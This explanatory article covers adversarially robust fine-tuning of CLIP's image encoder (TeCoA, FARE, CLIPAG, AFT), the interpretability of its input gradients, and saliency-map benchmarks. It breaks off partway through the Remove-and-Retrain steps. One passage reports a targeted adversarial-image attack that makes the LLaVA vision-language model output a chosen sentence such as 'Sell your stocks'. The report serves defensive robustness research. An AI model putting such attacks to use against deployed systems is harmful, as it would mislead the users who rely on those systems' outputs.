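# Perceptually aligned gradients and the interpretability of adversarially robust CLIP models

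## Background: CLIP, input gradients, adversarial training and superposition

CLIP is a neural network, released by OpenAI in 2021, that scores how well a text describes an image. The input gradient measures how much a small change to each pixel value would change that score. It has one number for every pixel value, so it can be displayed as a picture. In *CLIPAG*, Ganz and Elad (2023) displayed these gradients for photographs and cartoons. Standard CLIP's gradients looked something like noise, overlaid with a grid of blocks that appears because the model cuts images into square patches. Ganz and Elad then fine-tuned the part of CLIP that processes images, using images altered very slightly to mislead it. The gradients of this robust CLIP showed shapes that a person could match to the caption.

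Researchers call these gradients perceptually aligned gradients (PAG). The training objective has no term for how gradients look, so the change needs explaining.

### How CLIP compares an image with a text

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and texts into lists of numbers of the same length, called embeddings. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders together on 400 million images with accompanying texts from the internet. Each training step used 32,768 image-text pairs and adjusted the encoders to make the embeddings of true pairs more similar and those of the about one billion mismatched pairings less similar.

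"Similar" here means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed; their lengths play no part. With $\phi$ for the image encoder and $\psi$ for the text encoder, the score of image $x$ and text $t$ is

$$s(x,t)=\frac{\phi(x)\cdot\psi(t)}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|\psi(t)\|}.$$

This score can be used to sort images into categories for which CLIP never had labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. To tell dogs from boats, one embeds the image and the captions "A photo of a dog" and "A photo of a boat", then picks the caption with the higher score. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best model of Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way. That matched an early ResNet-50, a common image classifier trained on 1.28 million labelled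 photographs. The wording of the caption matters somewhat. Using a full sentence instead of the bare class name raised accuracy by 1.3 points. A bare name can also be ambiguous, as with "crane", which could refer to either the ImageNet class for the machine or the one for the bird.

An ordinary classifier has a fixed list of outputs. CLIP has a score, and therefore a gradient, for any sentence one cares to type.

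### The input gradient as a picture

The input gradient of the score is $g=\nabla_x s(x,t)$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values, and $g$ has one entry for each. For a small change $\delta$ to the image,

$$s(x+\delta,t)\approx s(x,t)+g\cdot\delta,$$

so a positive entry marks a value that one should raise to make the image fit the caption better, and a negative entry marks one to lower.

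The gradient's entries can be positive or negative and have no natural brightness scale, so they need some processing before they can be shown as an image. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) clipped values more than three standard deviations from the mean and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1, without smoothing. In such a picture, mid-grey means roughly "no effect". Rescaling also discards the gradient's overall size, so two networks whose gradients differ a thousandfold in strength could produce identical pictures. A noisy picture is therefore evidence about the gradient's pattern but not about how sensitive the network is.

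The term PAG has a second use. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, apply it to taking many gradient steps from a starting image towards a target class and checking whether the result resembles that class. A single gradient describes how the network responds near one image, whereas many steps can end far from the starting image. Tsipras and colleagues found both effects in their robust classifiers, but the two are separate observations.

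### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly in order to make a network go wrong. For CLIP as a zero-shot classifier, an altered image $z$ counts as one if its highest-scoring caption names the wrong class and if it stays close to the original:

$$\|z-x\|_p\le\varepsilon.$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and $p$ sets the norm used to measure the change. An $\ell_\infty$ budget caps the change to each pixel value separately. At 2/255, every value may move by up to two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. An $\ell_2$ budget caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. Ganz and Elad used an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.5, about the length of a change that moves every value of a 224-by-224 image by 1/255. The attacker may also concentrate the change in a few values, since moving a single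 value from 0 to 1 gives a length of only 1.

Standard CLIP has almost no resistance to adversarial attacks. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports 74.9% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs and 0.0% under an $\ell_\infty$ attack at 2/255, a change it describes as completely imperceptible.

The input gradient explains why such a small perturbation can change the similarity score so much. To first order, the most damaging $\ell_\infty$ perturbation moves every pixel value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the more harmful direction, which changes the score by $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. The sum has 150,528 terms, so even if they averaged only 0.0001, a perturbation with $\varepsilon = 2/255$ would change the score by about 0.12, on a scale from −1 to 1. The gradient determines the sign of the perturbation at each pixel value, so the perturbation looks like noise where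 the gradient does.

Adversarial training is the usual defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct label and $L$ for the loss, a number that is large when the network is wrong. The inner maximum is the worst perturbation within the budget. The outer minimum picks weights that do well even then. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training approximates it by projected gradient descent (PGD), which for an $\ell_\infty$ budget repeats three steps:

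1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the current, already perturbed image.
2. Move every pixel value by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Wherever the total change now exceeds the budget, pull it back to the limit.

After a few rounds (Schlarmann and colleagues use ten), an ordinary training step updates the weights using the perturbed image, and the process repeats with the next batch.

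PGD could miss perturbations much worse than the ones it finds. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which is good evidence, though not proof, that gradient-based attacks would not find much worse perturbations.

The best-known adversarial training methods for CLIP are TeCoA and FARE. TeCoA uses the text embeddings of class names as training targets. FARE needs no labels and trains the encoder to keep its embedding of a perturbed image close to the original encoder's embedding of the clean image.

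The word "robust" has another meaning in this field, which can cause confusion because CLIP is famous for being robust in that other sense. Radford and colleagues call CLIP robust because its accuracy holds up under distribution shift, that is, on images of a different kind from the usual test photographs. In *Robust CLIP*, standard CLIP scores 87.9% on ImageNet-R, which consists of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, but 0.0% on the same dataset under attack at 2/255. A FARE model with a training budget of 4/255 scores lower on the clean images, 80.2%, but keeps 61.6% under that attack. Here, "robust CLIP" always refers to resistance to adversarial perturbations.

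### Legible gradients before CLIP

The phenomenon was observed before CLIP. Tsipras and colleagues were studying why adversarial training reduces accuracy when they noticed that the gradients of robust digit and photograph classifiers followed edges and other visible features of the image. On their ImageNet subset, training against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of at most 0.005, little more than one brightness step, was enough to produce this effect. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used such gradients to make images. They drew a random starting image from a simple statistical model of a class, then changed the pixels step by step to raise a robust classifier's score for that class. This produced recognisable animals and objects, although the classifier was only 45% accurate. (A common measure of realism, on which lower is better,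 gave 36.0 for these images and 7.4 for those of BigGAN, a purpose-built generator.) In the same year Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, used the network's internal features instead of its class scores. They adjusted the pixels of one photograph until its activations in the network's second-to-last layer matched those of a second, target photograph. The result came to look like the target when the network was robust, whereas with a standard network the activations matched just as well but the image often still looked like the starting photograph.

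Adversarial training is not necessary for perceptually aligned gradients. Kaur and colleagues got similar images from randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's output over many noisy copies of the input, but they left the cause open. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers directly to have aligned gradients and found that these classifiers resisted attacks significantly better. The link between aligned gradients and robustness is therefore probably not specific to adversarial training.

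One cannot infer from a network's robustness that it sorts images as people do. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) pointed out that claims of human alignment in robust models rested mostly on visualisations. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared four robust ImageNet classifiers with 60 people who chose between two categories for each image. The classifiers predicted individual choices at about chance, 48.6 to 51.3%, while the majority vote of the other participants predicted them with at least 85% accuracy. On images optimised to make pairs of other models disagree, the four classifiers beat chance but did worse than the human majority. Those images were contentious by design, so the gap may well be smaller on everyday photographs.

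### Superposition, polysemantic neurons and sparse autoencoders

One of the proposed explanations concerns how the network represents features internally. A layer with $n$ neurons outputs $n$ numbers, which can be treated as a point in $n$-dimensional space. Many researchers think of a feature, such as "floppy ear" or "red", as a direction in that space. At most $n$ directions can all be at right angles to one another, so a layer can represent at most $n$ features without overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that a layer in a small network can store more than $n$ features in overlapping directions if each feature is rarely present. They called this superposition.

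Their simplest case has five features in two dimensions, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. When one feature is present at strength 1, a reading along a neighbouring direction gives about 0.31 even if that direction's own feature is absent. This false reading, called interference, does little harm when features seldom occur together, and later layers can filter some of it out.

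A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to activate it contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, so it was not responding to some subtle resemblance between cats and cars. Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, because a layer with two neurons, for example, cannot give each of five features its own neuron. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, because a layer with no more features than neurons can still have feature directions that do not line up with individual neurons. A count of polysemantic neurons is therefore only an indirect measure of superposition.

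Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the usual tool for pulling overlapping features apart. An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It rewrites a layer's activation vector $v$ as a list $a$, usually much longer than $v$, and then rebuilds $v$ from that list:

$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(v-b)\big),\qquad \hat v=W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}a+b.$$

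ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training minimises $\|v-\hat v\|_2^2+\lambda\|a\|_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second pushes most entries of $a$ to zero, so that only a few active entries represent each image. Ideally, each entry then stands for one feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows a CLIP neuron that fires for objects as different as cellphones and rulers, while an SAE entry for the same layer fires for parrots. Some of this selectivity comes from how the SAE is trained. Even SAEs with no more entries than the layer had neurons gave much more selective units, which the paper attributes to the sparse objective itself.

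### The two explanations

One explanation is that robust training makes the image encoder less sensitive to off-manifold directions, which are pixel changes that rarely occur in natural images, so the remaining gradient follows visible content. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) argues this for image classifiers. The other explanation is that robust training reduces superposition, so the gradient for a caption contains less interference from unrelated features. This idea draws on the preliminary link Elhage and colleagues found between superposition and adversarial examples.

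## How CLIP's image encoder is made robust

Researchers make CLIP robust by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model for a short while longer. This takes far less computation than adversarial training from scratch. Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that their two passes through ImageNet took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally. Four methods matter most for perceptually aligned gradients: TeCoA, FARE, CLIPAG and AFT. CLIPAG is Ganz and Elad's name for their robust CLIP. In *Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025) designed AFT, short for adversarial fine-tuning, to make CLIP easier to interpret.

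All four apply adversarial training to the image encoder alone. They differ mainly in what the loss compares the perturbed image with.

| Method | Training data | The attacker pushes the image's embedding away from | Perturbation budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | Images with class labels | The text embedding of the correct class name | $\ell_\infty$, 1/255 originally, later 2/255 and 4/255 |
| FARE | Images only | The original encoder's embedding of the clean image | $\ell_\infty$, 2/255 or 4/255 |
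| CLIPAG | Images with captions | The text embedding of the image's caption | $\ell_2$, 1.5 |
| AFT | Images only | The original encoder's embedding of the clean image | $\ell_\infty$, 1/255 to 4/255, plus a charge for large perturbations |

### TeCoA

One could adversarially train CLIP's image encoder like any other classifier, but this destroys its zero-shot ability. The review *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) attributes the damage to a loss of alignment between image and text embeddings. Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, therefore kept the text embeddings in the loss. Their method is TeCoA, for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. For an image $x$ with correct class $y$ out of $K$ classes, its loss is

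$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{s(x+\delta,\,t_y)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{s(x+\delta,\,t_k)}}.$$

Here $t_k$ is the caption "A photo of a ..." with the name of class $k$, and $s$ is the cosine similarity between image and text embeddings. The fraction lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the image fits the correct caption better than the others. The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimizes the fraction, and the training step then changes the image encoder to increase the fraction. The text encoder stays frozen, so the caption embeddings (1,000 for ImageNet) are fixed targets.

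Mao and colleagues also tried visual prompt tuning, which trains a small set of extra inputs without changing the encoder's weights. It worked better than fine-tuning when the loss contained no text, but worse when it did. Their approach improved robustness over standard CLIP by more than 31 points on average across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

The original TeCoA recipe used a budget of 1/255, two PGD steps per image and ten passes through the training set. Schlarmann and colleagues retrained the same architecture with ten PGD steps and two passes, which takes about the same computation. Clean accuracy on ImageNet rose from 54.6% to 70.3%, and accuracy under attack at 1/255 rose from 35.8% to 53.2%. Average robust accuracy on the other datasets stayed at 38.2%, so the extra robustness on the training classes did not carry over to other classes. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses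 the newer settings for its TeCoA baseline, so "TeCoA" in a recent comparison may be considerably stronger than the original.

### FARE

TeCoA's loss depends only on the angles between an image's embedding and the embeddings of a fixed list of captions. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that it therefore doesn't constrain the image's similarity to other captions, such as names of flower species, or the length of its embedding, which cosine similarity ignores. Length matters for vision-language models such as LLaVA, which pass CLIP's image features to a language model without normalising them.

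FARE, for fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings, removes both freedoms by using the original encoder as the reference:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

$\phi_{\text{org}}$ is a frozen copy of the original image encoder, and $\phi$ is the encoder being trained, which starts with the same weights. Training does not use the text encoder. The attacker perturbs an image to move its embedding under $\phi$ as far as possible from the original encoder's embedding of the clean image, and the training step updates $\phi$ to reduce that distance.

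Because the attacker is free to choose $\delta=0$, the loss also limits how far the embeddings of clean images drift. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that a small drift keeps every text similarity nearly unchanged:

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\text{org}}(x),\psi(t))\big|\;\le\;\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2}\,\big\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2.$$

The text $t$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so the bound holds for any sentence. This is why CLIP's original text encoder still works with a FARE image encoder, even for classes absent from the fine-tuning images.

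On 500 ImageNet photographs, the mean squared distance between new and original embeddings of clean images was 47.6 for FARE and 292.7 for TeCoA, both trained at 4/255. An attack at 4/255 raised these distances to only 81.9 and 335.0, compared with 903.8 for standard CLIP. TeCoA's embeddings therefore resist attack fairly well, but fine-tuning moves them far from the original embeddings that other systems rely on.

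Schlarmann and colleagues replaced LLaVA's image encoder without retraining anything else and tested the model on two captioning and two question-answering datasets. Without an attack, the average score was 76.2 with standard CLIP, 65.0 with FARE and 55.2 with TeCoA, again using the 4/255 versions of FARE and TeCoA. Under attack at 2/255, the scores were 2.3, 36.2 and 33.1. They also ran a targeted attack to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence, such as "Sell your stocks." At 2/255, this succeeded on all 150 images with standard CLIP and on none with the 4/255 FARE encoder.

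FARE's loss does not guarantee this compatibility with LLaVA, because it constrains only one summary vector at the encoder's output, while LLaVA uses the vectors for all the image's patches from the second-to-last layer. Schlarmann and colleagues tried constraining all the vectors and saw no improvement, so constraining the summary vector seems to be enough in practice.

FARE also works on image encoders that have no paired text encoder. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) applied it to one such model, DINO, in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. TeCoA does not work on these models because it needs text embeddings as targets.

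### CLIPAG

Ganz and Elad wanted aligned gradients and treated robustness as a means to that end. Their training data are images $x$ with full captions $t$, and their objective is

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{(x,t)}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le 1.5}\;L_{\text{sim}}\big(\phi(x+\delta),\psi(t)\big),$$

where $L_{\text{sim}}$ rises as the cosine similarity between an image and its caption falls. The attacker makes the image fit its own caption worse, and the training step makes the perturbed image fit it better. As in CLIP's original training, this happens in large batches (40,960 pairs), so that each image must also match its own caption better than the other captions in the batch.

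This is similar in form to TeCoA, but the targets are millions of different sentences instead of 1,000 class names. The pairs came from three caption datasets and a 4% sample of LAION-400M (about 16 million pairs). Ganz and Elad used five PGD steps per image. Freezing the text encoder saved computation and, they argue, stabilised training by giving the image encoder meaningful fixed targets.

Ganz and Elad kept the attack budget small because standard CLIP is so vulnerable that training against strong attacks might change the weights substantially and erase much of what the encoder learned from its 400 million original pairs. Earlier work on image classifiers had found that even a small budget was enough to align the gradients. They evaluated CLIPAG by its gradients and the images it helped produce, so its trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is less clear than that of the other methods.

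### AFT

Gong and colleagues began with a requirement about captions: a perturbation should not change an image's similarity to its caption. With all embeddings scaled to length 1, the quantity to keep small is

$$\tfrac12\big(\psi(t)\cdot\phi(x+\delta)-\psi(t)\cdot\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big)^2.$$

Computing this requires a caption for every image. But $\psi(t)$ has length 1, so the difference between the two scores can never exceed the distance between the two image embeddings. Keeping that distance small therefore keeps the similarity to every caption stable, and the caption can go. The final loss is

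$$L_{\text{AFT}}=\max_{\delta}\;\tfrac12\big\|\mathbb{E}_z[\phi(x+z+\delta)]-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2-h(\delta),$$

$$h(\delta)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\eta}{2\varepsilon}\|\delta\|_2^2 & \text{if }\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\\[4pt] \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The first term is FARE's distance again, with random noise $z$ of standard deviation 1/255 added to the image. The average over the noise, $\mathbb{E}_z$, is approximated in practice by a single fresh draw at each PGD step. The noise makes the attacker's problem smoother. The term $h$ penalizes the attacker's perturbation and becomes infinite beyond the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit $\varepsilon$. The constant $\eta$, also 1/255, controls the size of this penalty. Gong and colleagues chose this form of $h$ because it makes the training approximately equivalent to penalizing input gradients.

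With $\varepsilon=4/255$, moving every pixel value by the full amount subtracts a penalty of about 4.6 from the attacker's objective, while the distance term cannot exceed 2 for embeddings of length 1. In principle, then, an attacker who solved this problem exactly would never use the whole perturbation budget. Gong and colleagues nevertheless found that AFT and FARE encoders trained at the same $\varepsilon$ (1/255, 2/255 or 4/255) had average accuracies within about one point of each other, both clean and under attack, although the penalty might be expected to make AFT's encoders less robust. For most purposes, AFT and FARE can be treated as variants of one method.

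The set-up is also nearly the same, with two passes over unlabeled ImageNet images and ten PGD steps. For ViT-L/14, the large CLIP image encoder that LLaVA also uses, AFT took 94 hours on four consumer graphics cards.

Gong and colleagues also trained the version that uses captions, which directly tests the effect of text supervision. When trained on COCO photographs, the model had an average zero-shot accuracy of 48.9% with captions in the loss and 57.5% without. They attribute the difference to the limited variety of the captions. This fits the comparison between TeCoA and FARE, since training with a narrow set of texts adapts the encoder to those texts and makes it worse on others.

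### Comparing the budgets

CLIPAG's $\ell_2$ limit of 1.5 and the $\ell_\infty$ limits of the other methods use different norms. Changing every value of a 224-by-224 image by the same amount gives an $\ell_2$ length of $\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 388$ times that amount. An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 1/255 therefore allows an $\ell_2$ length of up to about 1.5, the same as CLIPAG's limit, while 2/255 allows 3.0 and 4/255 allows 6.1. By this measure, CLIPAG's attacker is about a quarter as strong as FARE's at 4/255.

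But an $\ell_2$ attacker can spread the perturbation unevenly. CLIPAG's main model cuts images into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and an attacker who put the whole budget into one patch could change each of its values by almost 7/255, more than any $\ell_\infty$ limit in the table allows.

To first order, an attacker can change the score by at most $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$ under an $\ell_\infty$ limit and $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$ under an $\ell_2$ limit, where $g$ is the gradient of the score and $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of its absolute entries. For a gradient that looks like Gaussian noise, $\|g\|_1$ is about 310 times $\|g\|_2$. An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255 then permits roughly three times as much change as CLIPAG's limit, and a limit of 1/255 permits slightly less than CLIPAG's. CLIPAG is therefore best considered weakly robust, comparable to FARE or AFT at 1/255. Ganz and Elad also trained a version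 with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 2/255, which produced similar kinds of images, so their results do not depend on the choice of norm.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

Gong and colleagues measured how much accuracy ViT-L/14 loses through fine-tuning, both on ImageNet and on 13 datasets not used for fine-tuning. The figures below are percentages of images classified correctly. The columns headed "attacked" give accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of the stated size.

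| AFT training budget | ImageNet, clean | 13 datasets, clean | 13 datasets, attacked at 2/255 | 13 datasets, attacked at 4/255 | EuroSAT, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard CLIP) | 74.90 | 72.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 62.65 |
| 1/255 | 75.92 | 70.11 | 31.30 | 7.12 | 31.61 |
| 2/255 | 74.60 | 67.06 | 44.12 | 21.46 | 24.74 |
| 4/255 | 70.88 | 60.99 | 46.30 | 33.14 | 18.56 |

Training with a perturbation budget of 1/255 raises accuracy under attacks at 2/255 from 0% to 31% and lowers clean accuracy by 2.8 points. Most of that loss comes from EuroSAT, a set of satellite images labelled by land use. The average on the other 12 datasets falls by half a point. Increasing the training budget from 2/255 to 4/255 causes a larger drop in clean accuracy, another 6.1 points. It raises accuracy by 2.2 points under attacks at 2/255 and by 11.7 points under attacks at 4/255.

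The change in accuracy varies widely between datasets. At the largest budget, accuracy on flower species falls from 79.2% to 57.6% and on car models from 77.9% to 63.4%, while accuracy on Caltech-101, a set of common objects, rises slightly. EuroSAT has ten classes, so 18.56% is not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Since accuracy on ImageNet falls much less than the average, Gong and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on more varied images would reduce these drops in accuracy. That seems plausible for EuroSAT in particular, because ImageNet's photographs look little like satellite images.

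The average robust accuracies also slightly overstate the models' robustness. In PCAM, one of the 13 datasets, the task is to detect whether a tissue image contains a tumour. The model with the largest budget scores 50.0% on PCAM's clean images and 50.2% under either attack. It probably gives nearly the same answer for every image, so the attacks barely change its accuracy, but it is useless for detecting tumours. PCAM accounts for about a fifth of the gain in average robust accuracy at 4/255 between the two largest budgets.

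TeCoA makes a different trade-off from FARE and AFT. In the comparison by Schlarmann and colleagues, TeCoA trained at 2/255 scored 80.2% on clean ImageNet images, better than standard CLIP's 74.9%, because it had learned from ImageNet's labels. On the 13 other datasets, its clean accuracy averaged 60.0%, against 67.0% for FARE trained at the same budget. On those datasets, TeCoA and FARE were about equally robust to attacks at 2/255 (43.6% and 43.1%), but TeCoA was more robust at 4/255 (27.0% and 20.5%). When both were trained at 4/255, FARE had higher average clean accuracy and slightly higher average robustness.

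The learning rate also affects this trade-off, so two encoders trained with the same method and budget can differ noticeably. When Schlarmann and colleagues trained a smaller FARE model with a learning rate ten times higher, robust accuracy on ImageNet at 2/255 rose from 29.6% to 34.2%, but average clean accuracy on the other datasets fell from 48.6% to 44.4%.

### Later methods

Most later work still uses text but tries to keep more of CLIP's original ability. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds guidance from the original model to a TeCoA-style loss, so its method partly resembles FARE. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* guides the training with richer text than class names. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP adversarially in much the same way as it was originally trained, which is close to CLIPAG's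 idea, but with robustness as the aim.

Later methods have improved only modestly on FARE's clean accuracy. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares eight methods, including all those discussed here. Its own method has the highest clean accuracy, or ties for it, in nine of eleven columns of results, and TeCoA has the lowest in ten. FARE, which is two years older, is often only about two points behind the new method. Such rankings also depend on the training data. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* notes that settings tuned on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small images, give worse results on full ImageNet.

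## What the gradients of robust CLIP show

Ganz and Elad made their gradient pictures with ViT-B/32, a CLIP image encoder that cuts each image into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. They compared standard CLIP, CLIPAG, and a standard CLIP averaged over noisy copies of the image. The averaged version's gradients matched the texts better than standard CLIP's but not as well as CLIPAG's.

The block pattern in standard CLIP's gradients comes from the encoder's first step. The encoder multiplies the 3,072 values of each patch $p_j$ by a matrix $W$, the same for every patch, to get a list $e_j$ of 768 numbers. By the chain rule, the gradient for that patch is

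$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial p_j}=W^{\top}\frac{\partial s}{\partial e_j}.$$

Every patch of the gradient is therefore a mixture of the same 768 fixed patterns, and the mixtures in neighbouring patches need not match at the border. CLIPAG has the same architecture, so the patches alone cannot explain why standard CLIP's gradients are illegible.

These pictures are selected examples without a score, and a gradient that merely traced the edges in an image would look like the object whatever the text was. Gong and colleagues ran a better test with AFT by changing the text while keeping the image. Standard CLIP's gradient hardly changed with the text, whereas the robust encoder's gradient changed more and highlighted the object the text named. This too is a judgement from pictures, but they also measured how well the gradients locate objects.

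### Three kinds of saliency map

A saliency map assigns each pixel a number for its importance to the score. The simplest kind uses the input gradient, usually taking the largest absolute value across each pixel's three colour channels. Computing the gradient requires backpropagation from the score through every layer of the encoder.

Grad-CAM goes back only to a late layer. Let $A_{ic}$ be the value of channel $c$ at patch $i$ in that layer, with $N$ patches in all. Grad-CAM gives each channel a weight, the average gradient of the score with respect to it, and then adds up the weighted channels at each patch:

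$$w_c=\frac1N\sum_i\frac{\partial s}{\partial A_{ic}},\qquad H_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c A_{ic}\Big).$$

The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 for an encoder with 16-pixel patches. Even after it is enlarged to the size of the image, it cannot show pixel-level noise. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Grad-ECLIP* that the last layer's patch outputs have no effect on CLIP's score, because CLIP builds its embedding from a separate summary vector, the class token. They therefore used the second-to-last layer.

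Their own method, Grad-ECLIP, starts from the class token. In the last attention layer, the class token's output $o$ is a weighted sum of vectors $v_i$, one from each patch. Grad-ECLIP traces this sum back to the patches:

$$H_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c \frac{\partial s}{\partial o_c}\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Big).$$

Here $\lambda_i$ measures how well patch $i$ matches what the class token attends to, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Zhao and colleagues used it in place of the real attention weights, which are concentrated on so few patches that the maps become nearly empty. The formula only requires backpropagating from the score to the last attention layer.

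### How well the maps locate objects

ImageNet-Segmentation has 12,419 test images with the object's outline marked, so a map can be scored against the outline in several ways. The pointing game counts how often the highest value in the map falls on the object. The energy pointing game measures what share of the map's total lies on the object. Mask overlap converts the map to a binary mask, then divides the area shared by the mask and the object by the total area they cover.

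Gong and colleagues compared standard ViT-B/16 with the same encoder after two passes of AFT through ImageNet at a budget of 4/255. They tested zero-shot classification and linear probing. For linear probing, they trained a linear classifier on the encoder's output and took the gradient of its class score. The figures are percentages, with standard CLIP first and robust CLIP second.

| Map | Task | Pointing game | Energy | Mask overlap |
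|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | Zero-shot | 25.77 → 71.15 | 31.32 → 53.98 | 2.16 → 4.31 |
| Grad-CAM | Zero-shot | 51.00 → 73.98 | 43.71 → 63.76 | 16.19 → 19.39 |
| Grad-ECLIP | Zero-shot | 86.61 → 87.40 | 60.54 → 62.77 | 25.70 → 27.97 |
| Simple gradient | Linear probing | 27.75 → 65.79 | 32.62 → 51.20 | 2.51 → 4.06 |
| Grad-CAM | Linear probing | 33.29 → 33.59 | 36.28 → 37.02 | 9.89 → 10.62 |

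A randomly chosen pixel would hit the object about a third of the time, since objects seem to fill about a third of the average image here. This estimate comes from masks made from standard CLIP's simple gradients, which mark almost nothing as object yet are right for 65.5% of pixels, so background must make up roughly that share. The highest value of standard CLIP's simple gradient lands on the object somewhat less often than chance. After AFT, it lands on the object 71% of the time.

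Mask overlap for simple gradients doubles but stays below 5%. AFT's training penalty favours gradients with few large entries, so the low overlap is less serious than it seems. A map that marks a dog's eyes and outline can score well in the pointing game while leaving most of the dog blank. Even so, these gradients are poor segmentations, and nearly half of their total still lies outside the object.

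Grad-CAM under linear probing hardly improves on any of the three scores, and its share of correctly labelled pixels falls slightly, from 60.55% to 59.20%. Its pointing accuracy is about chance for both encoders, so the method may not work in this setting. Grad-CAM's results on CLIP are also sensitive to implementation details. On the same test set, both using standard ViT-B/16, Zhao and colleagues got a pointing accuracy of 18.45%, while Gong and colleagues got 51.00%. Their results for Grad-ECLIP are much closer (88.99% and 86.61%). The 23-point gain for Grad-CAM comes from a fair comparison within one implementation, but another implementation might give a quite different gain.

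The result for simple gradients depends heavily on the encoder. Gong and colleagues also fine-tuned the larger ViT-L/14 on COCO photographs, and its simple gradients reached a pointing accuracy of only 28.88%. In a separate comparison with FARE, apparently also on ViT-L/14, AFT scored 33.19% and FARE 30.06%. These scores are at chance level even though the encoders had been adversarially fine-tuned, while Grad-CAM on the same two encoders scored 74.31% and 70.05%. Gong and colleagues note that simple gradients become harder to understand as the network grows. They still judged the pictures from ViT-L/14 to be better after AFT, so a gradient can evidently look clearer without its peak falling reliably on the object.

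When Gong and colleagues used COCO captions in the loss, pointing accuracy for the simple gradients of ViT-L/14 rose from 28.88% to 49.10%, but the encoder trained with captions had lower zero-shot accuracy than the one trained without them. Grad-CAM got slightly worse with captions (60.41% to 58.02%) and Grad-ECLIP slightly better (86.44% to 87.55%).

### Removing the marked pixels

The pointing game rewards a map for marking the object, whether or not those pixels help to classify the image. Remove-and-Retrain (ROAR), which *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced, tests the map by deleting what it marks:

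1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by their value in the saliency map.
2. Delete a fixed percentage of the highest-ranked pixels from each image.
3. Train a new network on the damaged training images and measure its accuracy on the damaged test images.
4. Repeat with larger percentages.

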